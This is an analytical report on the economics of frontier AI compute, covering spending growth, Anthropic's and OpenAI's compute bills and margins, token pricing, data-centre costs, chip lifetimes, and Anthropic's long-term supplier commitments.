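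The data fit the claim that efficiency raises spending, but we can't use them to separate its effect from that of a growing market or easier funding. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year and chips by 49 per cent, efficiency rises about 9-fold. If k stayed the same, spending growth of 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold would then imply an α of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. But k surely changed, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. With α at 0.5, doubling k would quadruple the best budget even if efficiency stood still. Early developers may also have spent less than they wanted to because investors would not yet give them more.

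### Jevons and Sutton

The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironmakers cut the coal needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal consumption then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because many more people bought iron once it was cheaper. Axios called the growth in AI spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox".

Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. When the price of effective computing halves, spending rises if buyers want more than twice as much and falls if they want less than that. In the illustration with α at 0.5, they want four times as much. Demand for a fixed ability doesn't respond to price, so spending on AI as a whole can rise while the bill for any particular old task shrinks.

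Jevons's argument does not depend on rivalry between producers. The economist John Sutton included that rivalry in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which deals with sunk costs, the spending a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. When the market grows, more companies can afford such a factory, and the market can become less concentrated.

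Other sunk costs, such as advertising and research, are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend on them to make their products more attractive. If buyers respond strongly to quality, a larger market makes it worthwhile for the leaders to spend more, and newcomers must match that spending. A market can therefore become many times larger and still support only a few leading companies. Sutton found this pattern in food and drink industries across six countries.

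Final training runs and the research behind them are sunk costs of this kind. To see what rivalry adds, suppose two equally efficient developers compete for a market worth $4 billion, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined effective computing. Each does best by spending $1 billion if the other does the same. If training becomes twice as efficient for both, each still spends $1 billion, because only their relative ability matters. If the market doubles in size, each spends $2 billion.

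Real competition is less extreme, because customers also value absolute ability and better models bring in new customers. Pilz and colleagues expect relative performance to matter most in fields such as securities trading and litigation, where one side gains by beating the other.

Sutton's theory also works best when higher quality raises fixed costs much more than the cost of each sale. This is true of a better training run but less true of a reasoning model, whose long answers make every use more expensive. And if rivals can cheaply copy a leader's result, the leader gains less from outspending them and may not recover its spending.

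So far, the two largest independent developers seem to be escalating their spending rather than saving money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled. It thinks Anthropic's probably grew even faster. Yet the five best-equipped developers, including the AI divisions of Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Sutton's argument applies to the contest for the best model, and much AI computing goes to other things, such as recommending posts and advertisements.

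### Could spending level off?

The best reason to expect a plateau is that current growth cannot continue for long unless the economy transforms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. They have outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of it. If they start at 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the total each year, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips.

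To sustain 4-fold annual growth at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks such increases are feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

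Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then have to make up the difference with more chips or accept slower growth.

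Developers have also found ways to improve models without larger pretraining runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had weaker pretraining than GPT-4.5 but more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of ability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. If such methods keep improving, or if customers stop paying for higher ability, the best size for a training run could stop growing.

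However, a limited supply of chips contributed to the pause in pretraining, as well as better methods. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to an estimate by Josh You reported in Transformer. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would probably have used half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips for its customers and experiments. The pause seems to have ended. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's measure of pretraining quality barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved since GPT-5.3.

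Slower growth in computing could also slow efficiency gains, because researchers need computing to find and test better methods. The calculation above leaves this out by treating efficiency gains as independent of computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes the link in a model of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In the model, progress on that measure is proportional to growth in computing. A developer that stopped increasing its research budget would then improve more slowly than a rival that didn't, so it is risky to be the first to stop.

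There is a strong case that the growth rate of computing will plateau towards the end of the decade, but a weaker case that spending will plateau in the next year or two. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Even if capital spending levelled off at 2026 levels, the industry would still need close to $1 trillion every year, and the spending would keep adding to the world's stock of chips for years.

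## How is the compute bill divided between training, research and serving customers?

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion. One training run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $140 million, would account for 1.4 per cent of that. The rest went on experiments, other models, Anthropic's own use of Claude, and serving customers. Outsiders used to estimate these shares from leaked figures, but Anthropic's prospectus now gives a firmer basis for estimating them.

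### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October with results up to the end of June, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. The company reports its total spending on compute and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware used these figures to estimate how much of the total went to research.

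| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Prospectus |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Prospectus |
| Free access to Claude | Up to $0.12 billion | Up to $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

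Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent of the bill and about 70 per cent of its increase. The Financial Times put the paying customers' share at about 25 per cent, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, though that figure may come from the same accounts.

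Some of what Anthropic counts as research is inference. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and that work uses chips that could have served customers. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt a task before it can receive a reward. So inference takes a larger share of Anthropic's computing than the 27 per cent used to serve paying customers.

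The quarterly figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first quarter's compute cost is the half-year total minus the second quarter's.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
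| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the weaker third quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. But its costs that quarter also included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Operating cash flow for the first nine months was $6.6 billion.

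Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI, but Anthropic's growth has been uneven. It spent $433 million in 2023 and roughly $2.4 billion in 2024. Business Standard reports $7.33 billion for 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Anthropic spent another $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### OpenAI's accounts

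OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

Around $17 billion, close to half of those costs, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Brockman's testimony implies a similar total for computing in 2025. The match is only approximate, because OpenAI also rents from other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for things other than computing.

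The best-known estimate of the split between research and serving covers OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, plus $1 billion for research computing whose cost OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, and so estimated that OpenAI had spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research and development.

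The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for three other developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving | Serving's share of the two | Source |
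|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI, from its prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI, from its prospectus |

All four spent more on research than on serving. The balance at OpenAI may have changed since 2024. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that inference now takes half or more of OpenAI's compute spending. He argues that developers would rather avoid this, because a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers is in effect conceding that further training isn't worth the money.

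### The final run's share of research

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's $5 billion went to the final training runs of models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For most of the models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that to dollars with a formula like the one in the section on training costs.

More was known about the hardware behind GPT-4.5. The estimate assumes that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give a cost of about $390 million, while using all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the roughly $500 million estimated for all the models together.

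Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that result with similar estimates for the two Chinese companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, though that is a lower bound because the research total still includes the work on them.

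The shares also refer to spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers are looking for errors.

### What a cheaper final run can save

If only the final runs get cheaper, the saving is

share of the whole compute bill saved = r × f × (1 − 1/g)

where r is research's share of the bill, f is the final runs' share of research, and g is how many times cheaper those runs become. Anthropic's r is about 0.66. It has not published f, but OpenAI's and MiniMax's figures suggest a range of 0.1 to 0.23. A 6-fold gain in efficiency would then cut Anthropic's bill by between 5 and 13 per cent, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion in the third quarter. If the final runs were free, Anthropic would still have to pay about 85 to 93 per cent of the bill.

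Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next big model would take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost $2.1 billion, or about a fifth of one quarter's compute bill. A 6-fold gain in training efficiency would save $1.7 billion of that cost.

The formula leaves out savings on experiments. Many experiments are small training runs, so a method that makes the final run cheaper often makes them cheaper too. If all of Anthropic's research computing became six times more efficient and the company did the same research as before, its total bill would fall by 55 per cent.

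When experiments get cheaper, a frontier developer can run more of them, and it has little reason to do only the same research as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

### The price of a token

Developers price inference by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, a far more capable model, according to Sacra. The price of GPT-4-level ability had therefore fallen at least 15-fold for input and 6-fold for output in three and a half years, or 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold a year. The true rates must be higher, because a customer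 who needs only GPT-4's ability can use a cheaper model than Sonnet 5.5.

Customers who want the best model have saved much less. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, nearly as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-4 at launch.

The price per task is a more useful measure than the price per token, because two models may need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical work by about 25 per cent compared with Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the company attributed both reductions to a mix of lower prices and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins.

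Part of the efficiency comes from serving many people at once. A model processes the whole prompt in one go, then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. When the chips generate several users' answers together, those answers share each reading of the weights.

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000, the rack needs about

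time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and (869 + 0.5B)

In the equation, 1.5B is the time for the arithmetic, 869 is the time to read the weights 1,000 times, and 0.5B is the time to read what the rack has stored about each user's text. A single user occupies the rack for about 870 milliseconds. With 869 users, the job takes 1.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per user, almost 600 times less. Beyond that point, the arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users no longer reduces the time per user. The equation describes ideal conditions, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the rack's output by more than a third after comparing its model with measured performance.

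A developer therefore needs enough customers to keep each rack busy, but it doesn't need as many as OpenAI has to serve them efficiently.

### Why use has grown faster than prices have fallen

The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about 10-fold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers together. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Even the 4.6-fold figure is less than half the growth in tokens.

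Cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them, but the way people use AI has also changed. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may use a few hundred tokens. An agent that fixes a bug may read thousands of lines of code, make a change, run tests, read the results and try again, calling the model at each step. Reasoning models use still more tokens because they write long drafts before they answer.

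Some companies already use AI very heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That amount bought about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, which cost a fifth as much per token.

Longer prompts also make each token more expensive to produce. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia's newest generation of chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if all of them had been running Kimi K2.6 and writing 1,000-token answers:

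| Length of the prompt | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long reduces the chips' output 40-fold. If users move from short questions to agents that read long documents, the same chips can serve far fewer users, even if answers stay the same length.

These comparisons of demand and capacity are rough. The token totals combine tokens from small, cheap models with tokens from large ones, and a fast-growing total may consist mostly of cheap tokens, such as those in Google's search summaries. Epoch AI describes its estimates as highly uncertain.

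Revenue is a better sign that customers value the extra use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of 7.5-fold a year. If their token volumes grew 10-fold a year, as the worldwide total did, their average revenue per token fell by only about a quarter a year. Customers seem to have spent much of the saving from lower prices on better models. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

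### What the margins show

The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported that Anthropic had a gross margin of minus 94 per cent on paying users in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving them for each dollar it received. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's margin that year was about 50 per cent. Anthropic's margin rose to 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 85 per cent in the first half of 2026.

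In that half-year, Anthropic's revenue covered its whole compute bill, including research, and left $7.3 billion for staff, partners and everything else. Serving customers now helps pay for research, whereas in 2024 investors had to cover the cost of serving customers as well.

The 85 per cent margin depends on how Anthropic divides the cost of its shared chips, and it has not disclosed its method. If $1 billion of the cost counted as research were counted as serving instead, the margin would fall to 79 per cent.

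A bigger issue is how long a model stays useful. A traditional software company can sell a product for years after developing it, so it makes some sense to leave development out of the cost of each sale. But models released in the previous six months brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic has to keep developing new models to keep its sales, so OnlyCFO recalculated the margin with half of research and development included. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the margin with all of it included can be calculated from the same numbers.

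| Costs deducted from revenue, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 85% |
| Serving paying and free users | At least 81% |
| Serving paying customers, plus marketing and partner fees | 66% |
| Serving paying customers, plus half of research and development | 55.5% |
| Serving paying customers, plus all research and development | About 26% |

The 66 per cent figure is the closest guide for a single extra sale through a cloud company, because the cloud company takes a share of the sale but the model already exists. Judging whether Anthropic can cover its own costs requires counting all research and development spending. Marketing and partner fees took another 19 per cent of revenue, so little remained for administration and profit. The gap between these measures will shrink if AI makes research much cheaper, as Anthropic hopes.

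The compute shortage also inflates Anthropic's margin. The company told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. A company in that position has little need to offer discounts and can give its scarce chips to the customers who pay most. Anthropic had also ordered much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, revenue rose much faster than the compute bill. Compute spending fell from 251 per cent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

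Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on computing in the third quarter than in the second, and earned $5.4 billion more in revenue. Each extra dollar of compute came with $1.25 of extra revenue, well below the second quarter's average of $2.08. This ratio understates the return, because some of the new capacity went to research, which may bring in revenue later. But chips are scarce, and large blocks of them at short notice are expensive. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, which Dwarkesh puts at roughly twice the market rate.

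If the shortage ended, these costs would fall, but rivals would also have spare chips and a reason to cut their prices. Anthropic could then keep a high margin only if customers still thought its models were clearly better than the alternatives. That was already less certain by October 2026. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival programming tool, had risen 10-fold since early August, and some of Anthropic's largest customers were pushing their staff towards in-house tools.

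## What does the infrastructure cost, and why is it committed years ahead?

Anthropic rents nearly all the computing behind those bills. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed by the end of June but that had not yet started came to $321.4 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies have to build and equip the data centres before Anthropic pays most of that rent.

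### A one-gigawatt data centre

The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they can use. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate assumes that a US hyperscaler owns the site and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 servers.

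Epoch AI's inputs imply that servers and network equipment cost roughly $24 billion, and that the building, cooling and power connections account for most of the other $14 billion. The bank Bernstein found a similar split, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of Bernstein's total, including about 6 per cent for generators and turbines and 5 per cent for transformers.

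Electricity costs much less than the equipment. Epoch AI assumes that the computing equipment draws 71 per cent of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly bill is then

1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

That is about 7 per cent of the total cost of ownership, which is the yearly cost of running the site plus an annual charge for the money invested in it. Epoch AI puts the servers' share at 60 per cent.

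Some estimates reach $50 billion or more per gigawatt. Estimates vary partly because analysts don't all measure capacity the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

Newer chips and private power plants also raise the cost. The London company Nscale is developing a 1.35-gigawatt campus called Monarch in West Virginia, with its own power plant and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report* puts the projected cost at $71 billion, or $53 billion per gigawatt, of which $35 billion is for chips. Epoch AI's model is based on older chips and power drawn entirely from the grid.

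### A $2 billion training run on a $38 billion site

Suppose the owner of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site writes off the whole $38 billion evenly over five years. The site then costs

$38 billion ÷ 5 + $0.9 billion = $8.5 billion a year

A training run that uses all of it for three months costs a quarter of that, or about $2.1 billion, roughly four times the estimate for Grok 4. But someone has to provide $38 billion, 18 times the cost of the run, before it can start.

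If a better method cuts the computing needed sixfold, the developer could finish the run on the same site in about two weeks. The run would cost about $350 million, but the site would still have cost $38 billion. The developer could instead train for three months on a site a sixth of the size, which would cost a little over $6 billion to build. Cheaper training therefore reduces the capital needed only if developers build or rent less.

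The example simplifies in two ways. It writes off the whole site in five years, which is too fast for the buildings because they outlast the chips. It also leaves out the cost of capital, meaning the interest and profit that lenders and shareholders expect. Epoch AI's method spreads the building's cost over a longer life and includes the cost of capital. These two differences roughly cancel out, so the result is also $8.5 billion a year.

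Anthropic's rent at Monarch is well above the owner's likely cost. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts, or about $16 billion per gigawatt per year. Spreading Monarch's upfront cost of $53 billion per gigawatt over five years and adding Epoch AI's figure for operating costs gives about $11 billion per gigawatt per year, before the cost of capital.

### How long do AI chips keep their value?

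The yearly charge depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. Epoch AI recalculated its model for shorter and longer lives:

| Life of servers and network equipment | Yearly cost of the site | Cost of a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $1.8 billion |

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, given that Nvidia releases new ones every two or three years. Amazon had cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five that year, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had raised the figure for its servers to five and a half.

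Rents rose in 2026 even for the six-year-old A100, which supported the longer estimates of chips' useful lives. The rise is good evidence that old chips can still earn money during a shortage, but weak evidence of what they will earn afterwards. Chips can also become uneconomic while they still work, because a site has limited power and its owner may earn more by using it for newer chips that do more computation with the same amount.

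Chips that few customers can use are riskier still. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, the rating agency KBRA considers Google's TPUs (AI chips that Broadcom produces) harder to lease to a new tenant than Nvidia's chips.

An even write-off also doesn't reflect how quickly equipment loses value at first. Under Cottier and colleagues' rule that equipment loses 28 per cent of its remaining value each year, $24 billion of equipment loses $6.6 billion in its first year and $1.8 billion in its fifth. Developers usually want the newest chips for their largest runs, so an even write-off probably understates what those runs cost.

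A shorter equipment life doesn't change the initial cost, but it means the equipment has to be replaced sooner. Replacing $24 billion of equipment every three years costs an average of $8 billion a year, compared with $4.8 billion if the equipment lasts five years.

### Why developers sign early

Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its contract for Monarch, signed in August 2026, covers capacity due in late 2027. Suppliers need that time to build the site, connect the power and obtain the chips. They also need a customer's commitment to pay, because lenders are reluctant to finance a data center without a tenant.

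Power requires the longest commitments. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements run for 20 years, with prices that rise each year and no cap on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. Its chip leases with Broadcom last five years, so these contracts will outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic limits the problem by securing buildings early and choosing many of the chips later.

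Anthropic has learned from experience to order computing early. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that it ran short in late 2025, after its programming tool Claude Code became popular, and had to limit free use and raise some prices. That December, Amodei described the company's future needs as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake. Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts.

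### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The amounts in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, and the terms come from the October filing, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Only after a default |
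| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
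| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After a serious breach or missed deadlines |

AMD has also agreed to supply computing that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, though that contract has no fixed sum.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum purchases and include a "true-up" clause. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would owe another $30 billion.

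Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that the cloud companies earn this money only as they deliver the capacity. Some smaller suppliers may never deliver theirs. Patience, a technology analyst, wrote in November that Lambda had missed a deadline to lease a site, which allowed Anthropic to end $34.9 billion of its contract with Lambda, and that Nscale had yet to find financing for its part.

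Once the SpaceX contract is fully running, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could drop the expense quickly, but it could also lose the computing at short notice if SpaceX withdrew.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion in September to $900.9 billion in November. New contracts account for part of the rise, and the rest comes from differences in what each total includes.

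CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported the earliest figure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reported the next one, from a later draft. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the October filing.

| Document | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | At least $518 billion | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD |
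| October draft | Over $600 billion | Also about $86 billion with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda |
| Public filing, 26 October | $782 billion to $807 billion | Larger deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of future TPU computing with no fixed price |
| Amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, without the unpriced computing |
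| Final prospectus | $900.9 billion | The same basis, updated |

The seven suppliers in the earlier table account for at most $646 billion of the final total. The rest presumably includes many smaller contracts, along with leases on buildings and power. The total excludes arrangements with no fixed price, which Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $150 billion to $175 billion.

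Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and permits. Anthropic would owe the remaining amount, about $680 billion, if its suppliers delivered. This figure is a better measure of how much Anthropic could be forced to pay than any of the headline totals.

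The payments also stretch to 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Another $381 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic would need annual revenue of about 1.7 times the third-quarter rate to cover that from sales alone, before paying any staff.

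### Buying too much or too little

Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes the risk that Anthropic loses sales if capacity arrives late, or pays for idle computers if customers do. The shortage was still affecting customers in November 2026. In a survey that Patience cites, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT.

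A standard inventory formula shows how much a developer should order when it doesn't know what demand will be:

best chance of having enough = U ÷ (U + O)

Here U is the loss from each unit of computing the developer lacks, and O is the loss from each unit it doesn't need. Suppose a unit costs $1 under a long contract and $2 at short notice. Each missing unit then costs an extra $1 and each idle unit wastes $1, so the developer should order enough for a 50 per cent chance of meeting demand.

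If a unit of computing costs $1 and would bring in $4 of sales, and no more is available at short notice, each missing unit loses the developer $3 in profit. The developer should then order enough to have a 75 per cent chance of meeting demand. During a shortage, it is therefore sensible for the developer to order more than it expects to need. But if each unit brings in only $1.25, it should order only enough to have a 20 per cent chance of meeting demand. A developer that signed its contracts when it expected $4 would then have far too much computing.

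Spare computing is rarely worthless, because a developer can use it for research. This lowers O and makes large orders safer. But research doesn't bring in cash straight away, and the developer still has to pay rent on the computing.

### Would cheaper training release a developer from its contracts?

Needing less computing would mostly not reduce what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Google's and Amazon's minimums are set in dollars, so Anthropic owes them however little computing its training runs use. Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. The Broadcom leases would add about $32 billion a year once all of them were running. If Anthropic's need for computing halved, it would still owe these four suppliers about $66 billion a year for whatever they had delivered.

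It could end the SpaceX contract and drop capacity from suppliers that had missed their deadlines. It could also use the spare chips to serve more customers or run more experiments. In that case, cheaper training would make the contracts more productive but no smaller.

The danger is greater if training becomes cheaper for everyone and demand for computing doesn't grow to match. Rents would then fall, and a newcomer could sign a contract at the lower price while Anthropic was still paying for capacity it ordered during the shortage.

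## Can developers with modest funds build competitive models?

A newcomer has no old contracts to honour, but it still has to pay for computing. How much it needs depends on which of four things it wants to do:

1. Adapt an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download its weights.
2. Reproduce a level of ability that frontier models reached some years ago.
3. Follow the frontier some months behind.
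4. Lead the frontier.

### Adapting a model or repeating an old result

Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it: continuing its training on a small set of examples, such as a company's past emails to customers. A common rule for the computing this takes is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A model's parameters, also called weights, are active when the model uses them to process a given token. For each active parameter, training takes about two operations to process a token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

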